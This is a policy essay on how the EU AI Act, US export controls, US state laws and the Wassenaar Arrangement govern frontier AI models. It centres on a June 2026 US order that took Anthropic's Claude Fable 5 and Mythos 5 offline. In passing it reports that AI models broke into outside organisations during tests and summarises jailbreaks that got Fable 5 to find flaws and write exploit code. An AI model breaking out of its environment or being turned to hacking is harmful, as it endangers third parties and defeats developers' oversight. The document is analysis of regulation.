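The strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", roughly the EU's term for frontier models. Under Article 51, regulators presume that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimates that a training run of that size cost tens of millions of euros in 2024. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, so the rules can still cover dangerous models if developers learn to build them with less compute.

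Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it, partly by attacking it to find weaknesses, and to assess and reduce systemic risks to the EU, including risks that arise during development. The developer must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. It must also protect the model and the hardware that holds it against theft and hacking.

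The developer assesses its own compliance, and the AI Office can check afterwards. The developer doesn't need a certificate from an outside laboratory or permission to release the model.

Independent experts wrote a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, that details how developers can meet the Act's duties. The code has chapters on transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models, and a chapter on safety and security for those with systemic risk. A company that signs can show compliance with the Act by following the code. One that doesn't sign has to convince the Commission that it meets the same duties by other adequate means, according to the European Commission's *Article 53*.

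*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta did not sign, saying that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI", but Euronews (2025) pointed out that it still has to obey the Act. TechInformed found no Chinese companies among the first signatories, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba appears on the Commission's list.

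### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. The Commission explains in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that the AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions and uses these powers when discussions are not enough.

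In July 2026, amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027. High-risk systems built into regulated products have until August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The amendments did not delay the frontier rules. They also strengthened the AI Office by giving it sole supervision of certain systems built on general-purpose models, according to National Law Review.

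The first test came almost immediately, because OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed just before the powers took effect that their models had broken into outside organisations. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By 1 September it had asked dozens of companies for information (Boursorama, *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*, 2026). Ten days later a Commission spokesman told developers to "get their house in order" and raised the possibility of a recall. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes this as the first time the Commission had publicly raised recall over specific incidents.

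The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had, whether these affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing their replies.

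Staffing limits how much of this the AI Office can check. Its evaluation unit had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Pour Demain, a think tank, has recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), Pour Demain and others complained that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check such things as how much compute a developer used, which determines whether the presumption of systemic risk applies.

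### When leaving Europe is cheaper than complying

The legal scholar Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels effect" for companies' tendency to follow EU rules worldwide because making one version of a product costs less than making two. Caputo and colleagues hoped that a British law on frontier AI could have a similar "London Effect".

To illustrate when market access gives the EU leverage, suppose a foreign developer makes €500 million a year in profit from European customers. A moderate rule would require extra testing before each release, while a strict rule would delay each release by several months.

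| The developer's choice | Yearly cost under the moderate rule | Yearly cost under the strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Comply worldwide | €200 million | €900 million |
| Keep a separate European version | €350 million | €700 million |
| Leave Europe | €500 million | €500 million |

Under the moderate rule, the developer tests every model and sells the same models everywhere, so people in Kenya benefit from a European law. Under the strict rule, the developer leaves the European market because both ways of complying cost more than it earns there.

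If the developer's European profit were €800 million, it would stay in Europe under the strict rule. But it would build a separate European version for €700 million and sell the less carefully tested model everywhere else. The European version would do little to prevent a catastrophe, since someone could use the less tested model to attack Europe from abroad.

Developers can't split every precaution in this way. A laboratory can't easily protect its weights from theft for the European market alone, and a test environment is either cut off from the internet or it isn't. For such measures, a developer has to comply everywhere or leave the European market, so access to that market could be a powerful lever over laboratory security, provided the law covers it.

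A developer could also stay in Europe and break the rule. If its worldwide turnover is €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. Ignoring the moderate rule saves €200 million a year, so it is profitable on average if the yearly chance of the maximum fine is below one in three. If the Commission would also recall the model for a year, costing the developer its €500 million in European profit, the break-even chance falls to about 18%. The threat of a recall can therefore deter violations even if the Commission never carries it out, but only if developers expect the AI Office to notice them.

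The signatures and the replies to the Commission's questions suggest that the leading American companies want to stay in the EU market. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the AI Act, according to a report linked by Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It is harder to tell whether the Act changed how they build models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, doubts that the EU exported its rules. It finds that American and European frontier rules developed together, with many of the same companies, researchers and campaigners involved in both. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI came before the EU had settled its own frontier rules. The companies had also already adopted many of the code's measures themselves, and a developer that would have tested its models anyway has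 had to change little to keep its access to Europe.

### Models that stay outside the European market

A developer can avoid the frontier duties by not offering a model in Europe. The amended text, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies to general-purpose models placed on the EU market. It also covers complete AI systems if people use their output in the EU. But if criminals attack a German hospital using a model sold only to American customers, the developer may have had no duties under the Act.

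Companies have held products back from Europe before. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the EU in July 2023, almost four months after the United States and Britain, after Ireland's privacy regulator raised questions. Apple delayed its AI features on European iPhones until spring 2025, blaming EU competition law. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next Llama models that could process images, citing unpredictable European regulation. The licence for Llama 3.2 then did not let companies based in the EU use those models directly, though Europeans could still use products that other companies built with them.

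These disputes mostly concerned privacy and competition, so they are weak evidence of how companies would respond to safety duties. They do show that very large companies can tolerate losing European sales for several months. A delay that long could last for much of an AI model's time at the frontier. Europeans would then get a slightly outdated model, after the rest of the world had found out how dangerous it was.

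Anthropic's limited release of Mythos in April 2026 is harder to classify. The company restricted the model to chosen customers because of its hacking ability, not to avoid European law. CSIS observes that no authority could have compelled Anthropic to hold Mythos back, and that another company might have decided differently. The Commission can now restrict a model, but only if the developer enters the EU market.

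### Tests inside the laboratory

The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but it also requires developers of models with systemic risk to address risks from development. If the exemption always takes precedence, the Commission may have to wait until a model is on the market before asking whether it was safe to build.

The possible investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic depend partly on this question, which Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raised in October. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the break-ins could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Legal experts had questioned that interpretation because the incidents happened during tests.

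The Commission's case looks stronger for a model that was already on sale in Europe when the developer tested it, since the exemption covers only the period before release. The case is harder to make for Anthropic's internal research model, which the company did not intend for general release. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but this seems to mean planned trials, and Anthropic thought its models were in a sealed environment.

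Developers can also use unreleased models in their daily work. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, internal use can count as placing a model on the market if the work is essential to a product for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. The Commission has also said that the exception for purely internal use doesn't cover models with systemic risk. But a developer could argue that using an unreleased model to design its successor is research. That would leave it unclear whether the Act covers some of the work most likely to lead to loss of control.

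A developer must notify the Commission when it learns that it is building one of the most advanced models, so a company that plans to sell in Europe may be answering the Commission's questions well before release. The Commission loses this leverage if the company later decides to keep the model off the European market.

### Weights that anyone can copy

The Act exempts open-source models from some of its documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. A developer that wants to publish the weights of a frontier model and do business in Europe should therefore assess the danger before publishing. Afterward, the developer can remove the file from its own website but can't recall the copies, and a fine would not remove a copy from the hands of a terrorist group that had one.

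The Commission also cannot rely on regulating the people who alter these copies. Its guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as its provider only in exceptional cases, with a rough threshold of modifications that use more than a third of the original training compute. Removing a model's safeguards usually takes far less compute than that. The threshold makes sense for a small firm that adapts a model to read invoices, but it can also miss people who make an existing model more dangerous.

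In the British tests, two open Chinese models were only months behind closed ones at hacking, so the gap is real. A developer that publishes weights from China and earns little in Europe also has little to lose from a fine of 3% of turnover. The cap on fines is never below €15 million, so the Commission could impose a larger penalty, but it would still have to collect the money.

European pressure could work better on open models in one respect, because a developer that wants European companies to build products on its weights needs them to feel legally safe doing so. That may persuade a commercially ambitious Chinese company to document its tests before release, but not one that releases models mainly for prestige or to weaken American competitors.

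### Governments with reasons to resist

The Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. European governments wanted to keep control over their own security, and a trade rule would have had little chance of constraining the Pentagon. If an armed force buys a commercial model, the developer still has duties for the version it sells to European civilians. A model that a government builds entirely for itself never enters the market, so the Commission has no market access to withhold.

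Europe needs foreign frontier models at least as much as their developers need the European market, so the Commission also has to consider European users before it recalls a model. Mistral is the only European company on the code's list that competes anywhere near the frontier across many tasks, and businesses that have built their software around Claude or GPT can't switch quickly. A recall could also deprive European defenders of a tool for finding security flaws while attackers elsewhere kept it. The supplier's government can cut off access too, as Washington did in June 2026 with its order on two Claude models.

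The United States can retaliate against a European fine. In August 2025 President Trump threatened extra tariffs and limits on American chip exports against countries with digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory. A large fine on OpenAI could therefore cost German carmakers money or leave European data centres short of chips. The Commission has to weigh those losses against a small reduction in a risk that the whole world shares.

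Little so far suggests that such threats have weakened the frontier rules. The EU delayed its high-risk rules, whose technical standards were not ready, but started enforcing the frontier rules on time. Uuk reports that the Financial Times described a renewed European push for a global AI pact in November, after Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress. But the Commission has not yet fined a frontier developer, which would test American tolerance much more than a list of questions does.

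### Could Europe accept another country's law?

The leading developers are American, so American regulators are better placed than the EU to look inside their laboratories. If the EU judged American supervision good enough, it could reserve its small staff for the cases that worried it. Such a judgment would be an equivalence decision, but the Act has no procedure for making one about frontier models.

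Under the AI Act's chapter on high-risk systems, a testing body outside the EU may certify those systems if its country has an agreement with the EU and the body meets European requirements or ensures an equivalent level of compliance (European Commission, *Article 39*). An explanatory passage reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 39* links this rule to the WTO's treaty on product rules. Frontier models don't need a certificate under the Act, so foreign testing bodies have no comparable certification to offer their developers.

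Less formally, a company could submit the documents it prepared for an American regulator, and the Commission could accept them, because developers may prove compliance by other adequate means. The Commission would be judging one company's evidence and could revise that judgement for the next model. The EU would probably have to change the Act to rely on the American regulator itself. It would also need to keep its power to recall a model in an emergency, much as Caputo and colleagues proposed for Britain.

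California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is the obvious candidate because OpenAI and Anthropic are based in the state. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and publish the evidence, while giving government bodies ways to verify their claims. New York's RAISE Act and a law in Illinois are similar.

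| | EU Act and Code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Models above 10²⁵ operations, or by designation | Models above 10²⁶ operations from developers with revenue of at least $500 million | Same as California |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
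| Outside evaluation | Required by the Code, with exceptions | Optional, but developers must say if they used it | Same as California |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

California does better than the EU on internal use, because SB 53 requires large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. California's authority also doesn't depend on where developers sell their products, because they are based there. But the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is trivial to a company with billions in revenue.

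Federal law could also override SB 53. The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft in Congress, used much the same framework as the state laws but would block state laws on AI development for three years. Three newer proposals, none of them yet law, would leave stronger state laws in place, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies. Either would give the Commission an American counterpart whose work it could examine, as Europe's aviation regulator examines the FAA's. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so the EU would have less to recognise.

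China would be a much less likely partner. Since August 2023 it has required a security assessment and registration for public generative AI services that could influence public opinion. These rules mostly concern illegal or politically sensitive content, and they exempt companies that develop models without offering them to the Chinese public. A voluntary framework from 2025 does discuss loss of control, but even if China made it binding, European officials could not easily check whether Chinese laboratories followed it.

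### Four shared measures

CSIS compared nine frontier AI frameworks, including the EU's code, six American state bills and Anthropic's proposal, and found four measures in all of them. Developers have to write a safety framework, publish at least a redacted version, assess their models' risks and take steps to reduce them. The comparison did not include China.

The texts differ mainly in which models and harms they cover. As of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI had identified about 15 models trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, which puts them above the EU's threshold but below California's. It had identified only three above 10²⁶, which were Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. The newer models behind that summer's break-ins were not among them, which suggests that outsiders often can't tell how much compute a developer used. The EU also covers large-scale manipulation and violations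 of fundamental rights, whereas the American laws concentrate on events that would cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

Many of these differences may not matter for catastrophic risk. The EU and California both cover chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. An equivalence decision limited to those dangers would not require California to adopt the EU's views on fundamental rights, and nearly any catastrophe would exceed California's thresholds.

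California's rules offer less protection than the EU's when an incident is small. The EU's code gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. California's reporting duty mostly covers incidents that cause death or injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk, though it also includes some cases where a model deceives its developer. The 2026 break-ins hurt nobody, so a company might have had no duty to report them in California. A European regulator relying on California's reports could therefore miss warnings it would want before something worse happened.

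Even if two laws had identical texts, a developer could publish a safety framework, assess its risks and adopt precautions, but do all of it badly. CSIS cites a rating by the nonprofit SaferAI that called every company's risk management weak or very weak, with the best scoring 34%. CSIS also notes that New York dropped a ban on releasing models whose risks were too high, so a developer there could publish an assessment that found alarming risks and still release the model. Before calling such a law equivalent, the Commission would have good reason to ask for an example of a regulator finding a company's precautions inadequate and making the company change them.

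## The June 2026 US export order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government judged a developer's precautions inadequate and used export law to make the company change them. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic in a private letter that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. By that night Anthropic had switched both off for everyone. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June.

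This time the supplier's government had the leverage, not the importers, and foreign customers could only ask for their access back.

### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic had released the models on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strict filters against hacking and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer filters and was available only to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that use the model to find and fix software flaws.

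Anthropic and the government had already clashed over who belonged to Glasswing. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic ended the company's access when the government asked, but the National Security Agency was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

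In the week of the launch, Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a prompting method that gets around a model's safeguards, and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call about something else with White House officials, who referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The next day officials told Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the models. A person close to Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes and no earlier warning. White House officials told Politico they had spent hours asking for cooperation and used export controls as a last resort, according to *How a warning from Amazon* (Nolan, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by 10 p.m.

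The two sides also disagreed about whether Anthropic had followed the rules. On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process for developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before release. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that officials complained Anthropic had not followed this process, while Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's release.

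### Why a rule about foreigners shut out Americans

Lutnick had sent an "is-informed" letter, which Commerce uses to tell a single company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict chip companies' dealings with particular buyers in China. The Anthropic letter was broader, covering every foreign national in the world.

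American export rules also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. A Canadian engineer in Anthropic's own offices therefore counted the same as a customer in Toronto. To block only foreigners, Anthropic would have had to block foreign internet addresses and also check the nationality of every user in the United States. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it blocked access for everyone.

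Nationality was also a poor indicator of who posed a danger. The order as written would have let an American criminal keep using a model with faulty safeguards but barred a British hospital from using it. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) adds that controls on foreign staff could keep out some of the researchers needed to repair those safeguards.

### What Amazon found, and what else worried officials

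David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, gave the government's case on X. He said a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak that made a "cyber weapon" usable, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. An official told Axios that other models on the market did not pose the same risk because none had reached Mythos's level.

Anthropic thought the fault was minor. Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tried the same demonstration on other models, and all of them could reproduce it, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and China's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the fault down, but Hoefer (2026) reports in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that at least one security researcher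 who saw Amazon's work called it defensive research rather than a jailbreak.

A British finding sounds more worrying than Amazon's. On 9 June Xander Davies of Britain's AI Security Institute wrote that his team had built a jailbreak in a few hours. After two more days of testing, the jailbreak could sometimes get Fable 5 to carry out several steps of an attack, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). It is unclear whether this influenced Commerce. Anthropic maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, and the British team had reported only progress towards one.

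A hole in Fable 5's filters does little to explain why Commerce also restricted Mythos 5, whose users were supposed to have access to its hacking abilities. Officials may have worried more about who those users were. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* describes a fear that China could copy Mythos by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic denied that the White House had raised Chinese access to Mythos in their conversations.

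Some critics suspected that the order stemmed from a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Sacks denied any connection between that dispute and the order. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that others thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous Mythos was.

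The government's reason for the order would determine which models it restricts next. Hoefer contrasts two possible tests. Under an incremental test, officials would restrict a model only if it gave adversaries something they could not get elsewhere, and Anthropic's comparison with weaker models would be a strong defence. Under a capability test, a dangerous ability would be enough. The capability test is easier to apply and lets a government act before an ability spreads too widely to contain, but nearly every frontier model has some ability that could count as dangerous. Commerce did not say which test it was using.

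### How the models came back

| From | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The general public | Project Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 US companies and agencies |
| 1 July | The general public | A set of US organisations, with foreign partners still waiting |

Commerce restored access to Mythos 5 first. In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick exempted the organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) describes the approved organisations as American institutions. That choice fits a concern about who held the model better than one about its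 filters.

For Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. CAISI, the government's testing centre, tried the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

If the old safeguards were that strong, the order is harder to understand. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". S&P Global (2026) reports that when a member asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. CAISI may have considered the safeguards strong overall and still thought this gap too dangerous to leave open. Without a published assessment, allied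 governments and other developers can't tell what Anthropic had to fix.

According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the company also agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick wrote that Commerce could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

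### Is using a model an export?

Lawyers doubted that Commerce had the power to issue the order. Fable 5 users send questions and receive answers over the internet, and the model weights never leave the servers. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that members thought existing law did not cover it. Lutnick also relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but applied it to people from everywhere.

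Rozenshtein still found the government's authority plausible. Weights are the clearest example of controlled technology, and a model's answers might also count if they helped someone build a tool for cyberattacks. Commerce could also argue that distillation makes access to a model almost as good as having it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers this argument weak because the deemed-export rule exempts compiled code, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

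Four members of the House asked in their *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026) whether Commerce had skipped the interagency and public notice process that the law requires before controlling an emerging technology. Kessler later said that is-informed letters do not need an interagency review. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down, but Commerce withdrew the order a week later.

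These doubts did not protect foreign users, because Anthropic had strong reasons to comply first and argue afterwards. Lutnick had threatened criminal and civil penalties, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

### What the allies asked for

G7 leaders met at Evian, France, four days after the order. On the sidelines of the opening dinner, delegates discussed with Lutnick and other American officials whether a few "trusted partners" could be exempted. *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) reports that the partners could be countries or companies, and that the diplomats did not expect a public statement.

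Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, responded to the order by saying that when others control your infrastructure, they can unplug it. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5 before it disappeared.

Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior official for digital policy, then went to Washington to sign a declaration on Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains. According to Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, his main request was assured access to advanced American chips and models, and he went home without even an informal promise. By September, ENISA had received Mythos 5 to test, but Europe still had no assurance about the next model.

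### Equivalence granted by the exporter

Trusted-partner status resembles an equivalence decision, except that the exporting country makes it. With Mythos 5, the US government assessed the customers instead of another country's rules, and decided whether the model was safe to export. It could also reverse its decision without consulting anyone.

The importing countries' own standards played no part. Countries lost Fable 5 at the same time regardless of how strict their AI laws were, and following the EU's Code of Practice did not help Anthropic keep the model available in Europe. Britain's institute had tested Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but the US government made the decisions to withdraw and restore the model.

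Export controls have a large advantage over import controls. In under five hours, the order cut off access to both models everywhere, including in countries with no AI regulator. No importing country could have done that. If a developer discovered that a model on sale could help someone start an epidemic, an order like this might be the fastest remedy.

An export order like this works only while foreign buyers have no comparable model to switch to. Anthropic said Kimi K2.7 could reproduce everything in Amazon's report, and a letter from Lutnick could not withdraw that model. The order also covered only who could use a finished model, and did nothing to make the training or testing of the next one safer, except through the promises Anthropic made to get the order lifted.

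In June, allies could not work towards trusted-partner status because nobody had told them the requirements. The status could become more useful to both sides if the United States published them. It might, for example, require allies to vet users and protect the model against theft, and promise in return not to cut them off without notice. Allies would then have a reason to improve their security, and Washington would have less reason to fear a leak.

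### Emergency measure or lasting policy?

Reiners thinks Europeans overreacted. He sees the order as a knee-jerk response to one alleged jailbreak, and thinks officials used export controls because they had no other tool. He argues that a government that wanted to coerce its allies could do so without hurting its own most profitable companies.

Much of the evidence from June supports him. Commerce lifted the controls after 18 days and let the public outside the United States use Fable 5 again. American officials kept saying they wanted a quick solution, and there is no sign they demanded anything from allied governments in exchange for access.

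The government's next steps look more like a policy. On the same day that Commerce readmitted the first Mythos 5 users, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved. OpenAI did this at the government's request but objected to the arrangement becoming "the long-term default" (O'Brien, 2026). In July, CNBC reported that a new government programme, Gold Eagle, would decide which partners could join a model's launch (cited in Quartz, 2026). A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

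In August the leading companies accepted a voluntary framework for government review. The developer would limit even its own employees' access to the model during the 30 days before a release and log who used it, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). The administration kept the framework secret, including which models it covers and who counts as a trusted partner, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Axios could not establish whether foreign governments would qualify as trusted partners. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the framework was still unpublished in September.

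Reiners is therefore probably right about why Commerce acted in June, but the government's influence over releases outlasted the order. Reiners himself wrote in October that American controls on frontier models had only tightened since the summit. The later steps were formally voluntary, but companies had seen what could happen if they refused. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the executive order's process.

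Washington sometimes relents when an ally loses access, as it did in October over Britain's testers, but it made that decision privately, like the others. By early December, Congress had passed none of the bills that would put the government's power to block models into law. Anthropic had asked for such a law in June, with a transparent process and the same rules for every developer. That law would let allies read the rules, but would not necessarily give them a right to access the models.

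## The Wassenaar Arrangement and export controls agreed among groups of states

A single government issued the June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. More often, the countries that make a sensitive technology try to control it together, because a buyer turned away by one could otherwise go to another. They do this through plurilateral regimes, which are arrangements among a limited group of states.

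The Wassenaar Arrangement is the export control regime for conventional weapons and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its 42 members include the United States, nearly all of the EU, Japan, India and Russia, but not China. Members agree by consensus on lists of controlled items, according to the Arrangement's *About Us* page. Each member then requires its own exporters to get a licence for anything listed. Every six months, members tell each other about arms sales to non-members and certain dual-use sales that they approved or refused.

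Suppose a Dutch company wants to sell a listed laser to a buyer outside the Wassenaar Arrangement. The Dutch government alone decides whether to approve the sale. If it refuses, it may have to notify the other members, so that German officials know about the refusal if the same buyer approaches a German company. Germany may still approve the German company's sale. The arrangement isn't a treaty and has no inspectors or penalties.

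### From COCOM to Wassenaar

Wassenaar's predecessor was stricter. During the Cold War, Western governments restricted exports to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), whose members could veto each other's proposed sales, as the Arms Control Association notes. COCOM's 17 members shut it down in March 1994. Russia joined the talks on a replacement the following year and was one of Wassenaar's 33 founding members in 1996.

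Once its former target had joined, the group could hardly keep treating it as an enemy. The founders declared that Wassenaar was not directed against any state, and they dropped members' veto over each other's sales. They kept the consensus rule for changes to the control lists, so any member can still stop the group from listing a new technology.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed in 1975, is also informal and works by consensus. NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* records that the group took over COCOM's list of atomic energy items. The group differs from Wassenaar in two ways that matter for AI. China has been a member since the 2000s, and members generally sell nuclear items only to countries that accept international inspection of their nuclear material. A nuclear sale can therefore bring the buyer under limits that inspectors check, whereas a Wassenaar licence depends mostly on the exporting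 government's judgement of the buyer.

### Listing hacking software

During the Arab Spring, it emerged that repressive governments were using Western commercial spyware against dissidents. In 2013, Britain and France persuaded the other Wassenaar members to control trade in this spyware. Hinck (2018) explains in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* that the members defined "intrusion software" as software that is designed to evade monitoring tools or defeat a computer's protections, and that either extracts data or makes a program run instructions from outside.

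The members controlled the technology for developing intrusion software and the systems used to create, deliver or operate it, such as the spyware kits that companies sell to police forces. They did not control the software itself. The entry on technology caused much of the trouble. Security researchers often prove that a product has a flaw by writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. Sending the exploit to the manufacturer, or even explaining how it works, could count as exporting this technology.

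People involved in the negotiations told Just Security that they had meant to restrict commercial surveillance systems, not the exploits that researchers use for legitimate work. But the listing did affect at least one company that sold exploits. Just Security reported that VUPEN, a supplier to America's National Security Agency, announced that it would sell only to approved agencies in approved countries.

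The researchers' fears looked justified when the US Commerce Department proposed its version in 2015. The department said a licence would be required for commercial tools that test a network's defences, and potentially for any exploit sent abroad or shared with a foreign national. A researcher in Texas who found a flaw in a German hospital's equipment might have had to wait for a licence before showing the manufacturer, while criminals would have ignored the requirement. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who later advised the US delegation, said in The Parallax's *Uncertain future for Wassenaar ‘cyberweapons’ agreement under Trump* that the control would "interfere with the ability of the Internet to defend itself".

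Commerce withdrew the proposal, but the Wassenaar entry stayed, and the United States could not change it alone. In 2016 American negotiators failed to get the other members to agree on narrower language. By the end of 2017 they had secured these changes:

- The entry on software now covered "command and control" of intrusion software, instead of anything designed to operate or communicate with it.
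- Software that only installs updates authorised by a system's owner was exempt.
- People could share technology without a licence when disclosing a vulnerability or responding to an attack.

The broad definition of intrusion software remained in place. The US Commerce Department adopted the control in October 2021, almost eight years after the listing, through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021). The rule took effect in January 2022, with an exception for exports to most destinations. The delay was mainly in the United States, since every other member had already put the 2013 text into its own rules, according to an opinion piece in The Hill by a member of the US negotiating group.

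A control on AI models that can hack would probably meet the same objection, because defenders need the ability as much as attackers do. The existing entries are unlikely to cover such models. They apply to products specially designed for use with intrusion software, and a general-purpose model that happens to write exploits well was not designed for that. States that wanted to list frontier models would have to define them by something measurable, such as training compute.

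Listing an item also doesn't mean that governments will refuse to license its export. In 2024, EU countries received 320 applications to export cyber-surveillance items and issued 293 licences and 13 refusals, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). The refusal rate may understate how much listing restricts exports, since companies have little reason to apply for licences they don't expect to get.

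### Working around Russia

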